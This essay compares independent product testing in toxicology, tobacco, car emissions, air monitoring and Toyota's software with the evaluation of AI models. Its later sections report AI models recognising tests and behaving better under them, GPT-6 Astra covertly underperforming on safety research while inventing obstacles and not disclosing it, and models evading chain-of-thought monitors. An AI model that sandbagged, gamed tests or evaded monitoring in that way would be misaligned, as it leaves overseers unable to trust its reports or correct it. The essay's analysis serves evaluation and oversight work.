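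In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), vom Saal and his colleague Claude Hughes pointed out that many of the studies with no significant effects had used a strain of rat unsuited to research on oestrogen. They also accused some industry-funded researchers of ignoring their positive controls, which are animals given a substance already known to have the effect in question. If those animals don't react either, the experiment can't show that BPA is safe, and researchers who ignore this can report a reassuring result without inventing data.

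The American Plastics Council, a trade group, funded a competing review from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, which called the evidence for low-dose effects very weak. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) complained that the Harvard panel had considered only 19 studies and that the report came out two and a half years after it was written.

Defenders of the industry-funded work thought the real difference was the type of study. Regulators rely on guideline studies, which follow a standard design and good laboratory practice. University scientists more often run smaller, exploratory experiments to look for effects the guidelines don't cover. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers and colleagues (2009) objected that the FDA had based its view of BPA mainly on a few industry-funded guideline studies. Tyl, who had directed some of the studies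 under attack, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that the critics had ignored the different purposes of the two kinds of research.

Both explanations fitted the evidence because the industry had paid for one kind of study and governments had mostly paid for the other. To tell the explanations apart, someone independent of the industry had to pay for both kinds of study.

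### CLARITY-BPA: the same rats and two answers

The FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, all US government bodies, created a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA. The FDA had already judged BPA safe at the levels people encounter, but *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* explains that the continuing debate was sending the public conflicting messages.

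An FDA laboratory ran the main part, a two-year guideline study known as the Core Study. Staff gave pregnant rats BPA, then dosed the pups directly from the day after birth, some for three weeks and others for life. The five doses ranged from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day. Other rats received a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control, and a comparison group received neither.

The government also funded fourteen university researchers, who studied animals and tissues from the same programme. They looked at organs and functions that guideline studies often leave out, such as brain development. They didn't know which dose each animal had received, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023).

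The programme removed many of the earlier reasons for disagreement, but the disagreement continued. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) describes the competing conclusions and adds its own.

| Who interpreted the results | Who funded them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the university researchers | US government | Harm at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms |
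| Core Study team | US government | No harm below 25,000 micrograms, possible effects at that dose |
| Badding and colleagues | Plastics industry | No harm even at 25,000 micrograms |

The three people who took industry money reached the most reassuring conclusion, as vom Saal would have predicted. The American Chemistry Council's BPA group paid for their analysis, and one of them works for Covestro, a plastics maker. But their conclusion was fairly close to the FDA team's. Two government-funded groups disagreed much more, by a factor of 10,000 in the dose, so at least in this case, scientists reached opposite conclusions without having different funders.

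One reason is that they measured different things. The Core Study team weighed organs and examined tissue under a microscope, while the university groups looked for subtler changes. The ovary was the only organ in which both reported effects, and those effects differed.

They also disagreed about how harm should appear in the data. Toxicologists normally expect a bigger dose to have a bigger effect, so a change that appears at 2.5 micrograms and vanishes at 250 looks like chance. Vom Saal argues that a high dose of a hormone can make cells less responsive, so an effect can rise and then fall as the dose increases. On this view, a change seen only at the lowest dose may be a real sign of harm.

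The disagreement is harder to resolve because some of the significant results could be due to chance. The Core Study team measured hundreds of things, and at the usual 5% standard about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if BPA has no effect. Badding and colleagues argue that the team found remarkably few significant changes for so many measurements. They also cite an earlier analysis, with Badding as lead author, that found no convincing sign of effects that rise and then fall as the dose increases. The university researchers give more weight to the changes that appeared in several organs at the same low dose.

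Regulators also disagree. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake for BPA of 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, about 20,000 times lower than its previous limit. The European Medicines Agency disagreed, citing CLARITY-BPA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a commentary on the dispute, cites the same programme to support the lower limit. Agencies in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current exposure safe.

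### Two measurements of DeepSeek's model

A company and a government now have a dispute of this kind over a frontier AI model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published test results that put its open-weight model V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, ran its own tests in April 2026. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, likened the model instead to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

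This dispute is easier to examine than the one over BPA, because both sides tested the same model and anyone can download it. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
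| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On the mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek's model did about as well as Opus 4.6, as the company's figures implied. It fell well behind on the last three tests, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. When the two sides ran the same science test, GPQA-Diamond, their scores matched, so the main disagreement is about which tests to run.

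DeepSeek may have left out tests on which its model did badly. Or the model may have seen published questions during training, which would raise its scores on older public tests. The second explanation is a good fit for PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, because they are held out, but it doesn't fit CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. V4 Pro may also just be worse at hacking than at mathematics.

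### What a gap of 460 points means

To turn many test scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from human exams called item response theory. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the task's difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises towards 100% as the model gets better and falls towards zero as the task gets harder. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the values of θ and δ that fitted them best.

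If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals e<sup>θ − δ</sup>, where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their capabilities. CAISI then rescaled the numbers so that each 200-point increase in capability triples the odds.

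GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds (3<sup>2.3</sup>). If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that DeepSeek's model solves only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time.

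Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times DeepSeek's odds, although DeepSeek's own figures put the two models roughly level.

Giving each model a single score means assuming that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. In the table, DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test but lost badly on PortBench, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. CAISI also counted its five subjects equally. Someone who mainly wanted help with mathematics would find a smaller gap, and someone worried about hacking would find a larger one. CAISI gave a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek's score, but this doesn't cover uncertainty about whether it chose the right subjects.

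### Whether to believe CAISI or DeepSeek

CAISI took sensible precautions. It committed to its overall set of tests beforehand, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, which helped to show that it had installed the model correctly. It also published a result that favoured DeepSeek, which was that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

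Outsiders still can't check everything. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has kept it private, which protects the test from cheating but also prevents DeepSeek from looking for mistakes in it. CAISI promised a fuller description but later stopped publishing its reports.

CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because the American government wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. It could choose tests that look fair but favor American models, just as a drug company can choose a comparison that favors its drug. Committing to the tests early doesn't rule this out, because CAISI already had a good idea of what American models were good at. DeepSeek has at least as strong an interest in the opposite result, and it chose which scores to report.

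AISI's cyber tests put V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. This partly supports CAISI, because the lag is closer to its estimate than to DeepSeek's, but AISI measured only one kind of ability and Britain is a close American ally. A lag of around six months on hard, practical tasks is more believable than a lag of two. DeepSeek's claim is well supported on mathematics and science questions.

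### GLM-5.2

Two months later CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai had rated its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, but judged its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on that test than the older Opus 4.6.

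CAISI again tried to be fair. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used the company's prompt for mathematics questions, without which the model scored 5–10% lower. But it had changed its set of tests since May, dropping abstract reasoning and adding a test of hacking. Such changes make sense as models improve, though they make it harder to compare the lags in different reports.

The July assessment also covered safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. This is a strong argument for outside testing, since a company can avoid an embarrassing result by not running the test. The comparison was uneven in one respect,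 because CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. CAISI explained that people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers would have no such filters either.

Neither report measures harm. The DeepSeek evaluation covers what a model can do, and the GLM assessment adds which requests it will carry out in a test. A model that trails by eight months could still cause more damage than the leader if criminals can download it, remove its safeguards and run it cheaply.

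### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Learning whether payment itself changes results would require varying who pays while holding everything else constant. AI is well suited to this because several evaluators can test identical copies of a model. An organiser could give them all the same task and decide at random whether the developer or a common fund pays each one. It could separately randomise whether the developer may choose who gets the next contract. If developer-paid evaluators were lenient only when the developer controlled future work, independent assignment would matter more than a common fund.

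Duflo and colleagues could not separate these effects with 473 plants, and there are far fewer frontier developers. The organiser could address this by randomising individual tests, since each model undergoes dozens. A second team would need to repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Otherwise the organiser would know that the evaluators disagreed but not who was right.

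Funding experiments won't help when people disagree about what the results mean. Before another programme like CLARITY-BPA, the two sides could write down which measurements matter and what pattern of results would change their minds, then have reviewers judge the data without knowing who produced or funded them.

The DeepSeek dispute would be the easiest to resolve. A testing institute in a country with no leading AI company could run both DeepSeek's chosen tests and CAISI's on the same copy of V4 Pro, if CAISI shared PortBench in confidence. If the model was two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on the other, both sides would have measured correctly, and could then argue about which tasks matter.

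## Whether a product behaves the same under test as in use

Changing who pays for a test won't help if the test itself is misleading. From 1967 to 1987 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, measured the tar and nicotine in cigarettes at its own laboratory. It had nothing to sell and tested every brand the same way, yet smokers could learn very little from its figures about how much tar they would inhale.

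Other tests fail because the product responds to signs of a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, or because people behave better when they know the date of an inspection. All three problems could affect tests of AI, but they need different remedies.

### The cigarette machine

The FTC's machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O’Connor and Sweeney, 2001) traces these settings to tobacco industry researchers who chose them arbitrarily in the 1930s. In a Federal Register (2008) notice, the FTC explained that it had wanted a standard way to compare brands, at a time when most health officials thought less tar would mean less lung cancer. It never meant the machine to imitate a person.

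People draw roughly twice as much smoke a minute as the machine did. Across 32 studies, the average puff was 43 millilitres and the average gap between puffs was 34 seconds, compared with 58 seconds for the machine. The comparison between brands might still have been valid if people smoked every brand in the same way. But smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so they tend to take bigger or more frequent puffs from a weaker cigarette.

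Cigarette makers lowered their machine readings mainly by putting rings of tiny holes in the filter. The holes let in air, which dilutes the smoke. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air from the holes, a smoker needs a puff of 35/(1 − *d*) millilitres to get as much smoke as the machine would draw from an undiluted cigarette. Kozlowski and colleagues give figures for several brands:

| Cigarette | Air from the holes | Puff needed to make up for it |
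|---|---|---|
| Marlboro (full flavour) | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

A Marlboro Light smoker could cancel the dilution with an extra 10 millilitres a puff, probably without noticing, because the holes make the cigarette easier to draw on and the diluted smoke feels less harsh. Hardly anyone could take the 206-millilitre puff needed to do the same with a Carlton, but a Carlton smoker could take more puffs or cover the holes. The holes are close enough to the mouth for lips or fingers to block them by accident. In one experiment, smokers who covered the holes with their lips more than doubled the carbon monoxide they took in from a brand rated at 1 milligram of tar. Blocking the holes of a Marlboro Light, the best-selling brand, made no difference, so its smokers more likely compensated by taking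 bigger puffs.

Only 2% of cigarettes had machine-measured ratings of 15 milligrams of tar or less in 1968, but by 2007 more than 83% of those sold did, according to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2007). Yet a 2001 National Cancer Institute review found no convincing evidence that the new designs had done much to reduce disease.

The companies knew that smokers could take in more than the machine measured. One industry document from 1978 described a design that would give a low reading on the machine while letting a smoker get more by puffing faster, and called this a marketing opportunity. The FTC acted against one extreme case, a brand called Barclay. In the early 1980s it revoked Barclay's 1-milligram rating because the cigarette's unusual ventilation channels made the machine's readings inaccurate, and a court agreed that the advertised figure was deceptive.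 Ordinary ventilation holes also made the readings misleading, but less conspicuously.

In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, explaining in *Cigarette Tar and Nicotine Testing* (1987) that the equipment needed expensive updating and that the industry already produced the same data by the same method. From then on, an industry laboratory did the testing and the FTC collected the results from the companies. The government's laboratory had used the same settings for 20 years, so its figures were already misleading, and keeping it open would not have made smokers any better informed.

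In 1997 the FTC proposed adding a second test with more intense smoking. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the old test, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. No agreed replacement emerged, and the FTC admitted it lacked the expertise to design one. In November 2008 it withdrew its 1966 guidance, which had generally allowed companies to advertise tar and nicotine figures if they came from the machine test. It had concluded that the figures were likely to mislead people and that its name gave them undeserved authority.

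The four largest American cigarette manufacturers objected to the FTC withdrawing its support for the standard test. Some argued that consumers would have no way to compare brands without it, and Philip Morris warned that companies might each choose their own method. This was a reasonable worry, but the standard figures weren't giving consumers a useful comparison either. The FTC had known the test's limits when testing began, but supported it for 41 years.

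### The cars that recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen's cars would have passed an honest laboratory test no matter how often anyone repeated it. The problem emerged because a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, recalls that the ICCT, which wasn't looking for fraud, hoped to show European lawmakers that clean diesel cars were feasible.

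*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions from three cars driven on motorways, city streets and mountain roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hills.

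California's official laboratory also tested the two Volkswagens, and both emitted about half the limit or less. Diesel cars normally pollute more just after a cold start, but that didn't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines. The Passat's equipment was also capable of working, since the car could stay below the limit on flat motorway with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues accused no one and confined their conclusions to the three cars.

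The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then began their own investigations. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's later tests showed that the repaired cars still polluted too much. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the two agencies demanded an explanation. Volkswagen's engineers admitted on 3 September 2015 that the cars contained software designed to cheat the test.

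The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The EPA already checked a few dozen cars a year at its own laboratory after they had gone on sale, but those checks hadn't revealed the problem. More checks would probably not have helped, because the software could recognise the official test no matter who ran it. The university had an advantage because it tested the cars somewhere else.

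A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) warned carmakers to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet. It didn't specify the tests, so carmakers wouldn't know what to program a car to look for. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the new tests would include driving on roads, and CARB began looking for similar software in other manufacturers' cars. The ICCT (2014) reported that a working group in Europe was already preparing road tests. These became part of the approval of new car types there in 2017.

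Road tests are harder to repeat than laboratory tests, since traffic, weather and hills all affect the result. Europe at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for this. A regulator that wants a more realistic test may therefore have to accept a less precise one.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Anyone who knows when the inspector is coming can get a better result without altering the product. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the dates in advance.

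*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on days when air monitors ran and days when they didn't. The satellite passed over each site at about 10:30 every morning and estimated particle levels from how the particles scattered and absorbed sunlight. Around sites that ran monitors one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

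That average is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap grew to more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost disappeared after a period of clean air. So the monitors were least reliable when a county was most likely to break the rules.

Weather probably doesn't explain the gap, because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired. Local governments may have contributed to the gap. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. Such warnings are legal and may do some good. The satellite data can't show which factories cut their emissions, or whether anyone asked them to.

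### What carries over to AI

AI testers can repeat the FTC's mistake. Suppose a safeguard fails for 1% of harmful requests. A tester who makes each request once will report that it works 99% of the time, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Real attempts aren't fully independent, but a user's persistence still matters, just as it mattered that smokers puffed more deeply than the test assumed. The 99% figure can therefore mislead even if the model behaves the same under test as in use.

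The problem with air monitors applies more to AI companies than to their models. If evaluators visit on agreed dates, a company could watch its internal AI agents more closely during visits and relax afterwards. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but outsiders also have no way to check that is equivalent to the satellite data Zou used. Continuous access for evaluators would help, as daily monitoring did for air pollution.

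Volkswagen's case is the closest parallel to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, whereas a model can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and many tests contain obviously artificial situations. So an investigator can't expect to find a line of code that explains the behaviour, or an engineer who can admit to writing it.

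### How often models can recognise a test

Researchers have mainly measured evaluation awareness by asking a model whether something is a test or by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and had each model classify them. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both people and models were better at identifying tests of AI agents than tests of chatbots.

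A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested may never consider the question unprompted. Reading its reasoning is a better way to find out whether it does. When Anthropic ran automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of the conversations that it might be in a test.

By 2026 this had become a practical problem for evaluators. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what it could learn from its own tests.

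These figures don't form a trend, because the tests and methods differed. Counting remarks also misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Astra writes less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were instructed to. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired, said he was "deeply worried" by this loss of visibility. OpenAI accepts that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

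### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, just as a careful driver may drive the same way with an examiner in the car. Evidence that models recognise tests is therefore not enough to show that the results are wrong. There must also be evidence that recognising a test changes how they behave.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best evidence that a product behaves the same under test as in use. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

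The models' reasoning often included the possibility that they were being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when the researchers reduced it. The training may still have made the models more honest, but some of the large apparent improvement may have come from their recognising tests, and that part might disappear in ordinary use.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This could mean that Astra is better behaved, or that it is better at recognising tests and behaves well when it recognises one.

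A model may also behave differently under test without trying to mislead anyone. It may treat an obviously fictional situation as fiction and do something it would not do to a real person. The test would then make the model look worse than it is.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can behave differently under test by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse at a task than it could, perhaps to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Showing this requires evidence that the model had the ability and didn't use it, which is difficult to get because models also fail tasks for ordinary reasons.

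OpenAI came close to showing this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and making up obstacles while helping with some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research on making AI more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in both.

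The tasks were matched, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference well. Astra tended to do worse when it had ethical doubts about the work, and it didn't tell users that it was holding back. Some of the tasks involved work like training models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

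OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that Astra covertly underperformed, but it isn't evidence that Astra was reacting to a test, because it compared two kinds of work rather than a test with real use. It also doesn't show that Astra was trying to appear less capable, since the model may have disliked the task.

The finding should still worry anyone who tests for dangerous abilities, because those tests involve telling a model to do objectionable things, such as break into a network. If the same doubts made a model try less hard, its score would understate what it could do for a criminal who found a way to remove them. Astra showed no sign of this on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which it solved.

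In tests of ability, a success is much more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be incapable, unwilling or badly set up. The reverse is true of tests of good behaviour. A model that deceives someone in a realistic test has shown a real weakness, while one that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

### Remedies and their limits

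The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from tasks that people have actually given to a model. Road tests of diesel cars took the same approach, but AI testers can't always test in real conditions, because nobody should let an agent attack a real hospital to find out whether it would. Real conversations also contain private information, which testers have to remove without leaving signs of editing.

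Tests may not need to imitate real use perfectly. If a model often can't tell the two apart, it has to treat ordinary work as a possible test, and it may behave well in both. Extra tests that are not specified in advance put similar pressure on carmakers. But this works only for models that behave well when they suspect a test, and it gives no protection if they become good enough at telling tests from real use.

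Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, because developers observe what users and models do in actual use. But it can detect harm only after the harm has begun, and developers can't monitor copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Monitors also miss problems. OpenAI's mostly failed to detect Astra's underperformance, even though the model was working inside the company.

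Ruling out rare misbehaviour also takes a lot of data. If an evaluator examines *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 clean sessions, assuming the evaluator always recognises misbehaviour.

Inspecting a model's internals could help because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Researchers can look for internal activity associated with recognising a test, then see whether suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. But these methods aren't dependable yet. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI researchers trained some models to underperform. A separate team tried several methods, including some that used access to the models' internals, but could not reliably identify those models.

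### What would settle the question

OpenAI's comparison could be extended to evaluation awareness. An outside evaluator could take tasks from real use, with the users' permission, and make two versions of each that differed only in how much they resembled a test. The evaluator would randomly assign the versions and measure how often the model recognised the test and how often it broke a rule. If the model usually recognised the more artificial version as a test but broke the rule equally often in both, there would be much less reason to distrust ordinary tests of that behaviour.

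The same approach could help detect underperformance. Testers could present a hacking task as an attack in one version and as authorised security work in another. A large difference in scores would show that the lower one wasn't the limit of the model's ability. Equal scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might underperform in both.

Neither experiment can show whether a model behaves differently in situations that testers haven't thought to imitate. To find out, a developer would have to publish, before release, how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour in use, and then let an outside evaluator count the cases in a random sample of real sessions. If several models misbehaved much more often than developers had predicted from the tests, the tests would need replacing, even if nobody could prove that the models had recognised they were being tested.

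## How much of the product the tester must be able to see

A tester who suspects that a product behaves differently under test can try to look inside it. The maker will usually object that the contents are secret, and it isn't obvious how much more the tester would learn. American governments have obtained source code in disputes over runaway cars and voting machines. Inspecting the code revealed serious weaknesses in both, but it was much more useful for finding what could go wrong than for explaining a particular accident.

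### Four months with Toyota's software

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls engine power, with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers later reported that their cars had sped up on their own. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick, but these problems didn't explain every report. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA engineers whether the electronics could be the cause.

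NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the throttle system's design and source code. The engineers used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for a way the throttle could open without the driver's input. They also exposed six cars, bought from owners who had complained, to strong electromagnetic interference, which sometimes slowed or stalled the engines but never made them race.

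The search of the code found no cause either. The team did find a weakness in one car's pedal, where a tiny crystal of tin had caused a partial short circuit. A second, specific fault could then in theory open the throttle, but such faults should have left error codes, and warranty records showed no sign of them. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large accelerations, but added that failing to find proof did not mean the electronics couldn't cause them. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful and told reporters that there was no electronic cause.

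NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, an appendix on the software, explains that the team had only four months, from mid-April to mid-August 2010, and concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. The engineers read the code in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and encrypted their own analysis tools to protect them. Toyota answered more than 100 formal requests and flew in specialists, so the team had plenty of help but relied on the company for much of what it knew.

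### Eighteen months with the same software

Lawyers suing Toyota later hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes leading a team of seven that studied the code in a secure room in Maryland. He then testified in an Oklahoma trial over a 2007 Camry crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger.

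*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for that trial, explained how the software could fail. The software ran 24 tasks at once. One of them, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the safety checks. The software kept no backup copy of its record of which tasks were running, so a single corrupted bit of memory could stop Task X. The throttle would then stay where it was, and many of the checks meant to catch the problem would stop too. In one test, after Task X failed, a car accelerated for about 30 seconds and passed 90 miles per hour.

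Barr also said that NASA had lacked important information. It never received the source code for a second chip that monitored the main one; Toyota itself didn't have a copy. Toyota had told NASA that a critical area of memory was at most 41% full, whereas Barr calculated 94%. NASA had also been told, wrongly according to Barr, that the main chip's memory could detect and correct errors.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
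|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Vehicles | Mainly the four-cylinder 2005 Camry | Several models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Monitor chip's code | Not supplied, according to Barr | Reviewed |
| Who paid | US government | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| What they had to show | Evidence that electronics caused the reported accelerations | That software more likely than not caused one crash |

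The jury found Toyota responsible and awarded $1.5 million to each victim. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on further damages.

### What the Toyota dispute left open

The two teams contradicted each other less than the headlines suggested. NASA had not ruled out a software fault, and Barr told the jury that he couldn't identify the specific defect with complete certainty. His conclusion about the crash also relied on evidence outside the code, including the car's stopping distance and an eyewitness account of the driver braking.

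NHTSA rejected Barr's theory when a Corolla owner cited it in a petition. The agency objected in the Federal Register (2015) that Barr had stopped Task X only artificially and had not reproduced the failure in ordinary driving. In those tests, pressing the brake after the failure cut the engine's power, but drivers who complained typically described a sudden surge at low speed with brakes that didn't work. The Corolla also used a different supplier's software.

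When asked to reproduce the failure, Barr said that nobody could test every possibility. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2<sup>24</sup>, or almost 17 million, combinations, even before accounting for the car's speed or the driver's actions. Restarting the car also erased evidence of the failure. Both points may be true, but they make the theory very hard to disprove.

NHTSA also had data from recorders that store a car's speed and pedal positions just before a crash. Of 163 complaints that the Corolla owner had selected, NHTSA attributed 105 to the driver pressing the wrong pedal or braking late, but it had supporting recorder data for only 17 of those. The recorders take a reading only once a second, so they can miss a brief press of the pedal. Still, their data bears directly on what the driver did, which source code can't show.

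NHTSA's explanation is convincing for most surges in car parks. It is less convincing for the Oklahoma crash, which involved the Camry software Barr had studied. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (Federal Register, 2016) repeated that nobody had identified a specific, reproducible way for the software to cause unintended acceleration. Whether the software caused the Oklahoma crash remains disputed.

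Giving one tester full access to a product doesn't help anyone else check that tester's work. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to determine how the government reached its conclusions.

### California's voting machines

Security weaknesses are easier to prove than the cause of an old crash, because a tester can exploit them. In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, ordered a review of voting machines that the state had approved. Laboratories paid by the vendors had tested the machines against federal standards.

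Bowen hired the University of California to assemble teams to read the source code, study the documents and attack the machines. The state's guidance cited a federal advisory committee's recommendation for open-ended testing with complete source code and working equipment (California Secretary of State, 2007). The committee wanted testers to consider well-funded attackers and attackers inside the vendors. electionline (2007) reported that the work was expected to cost $1.8 million, with the vendors paying most of it. The state still chose the testers and controlled their work.

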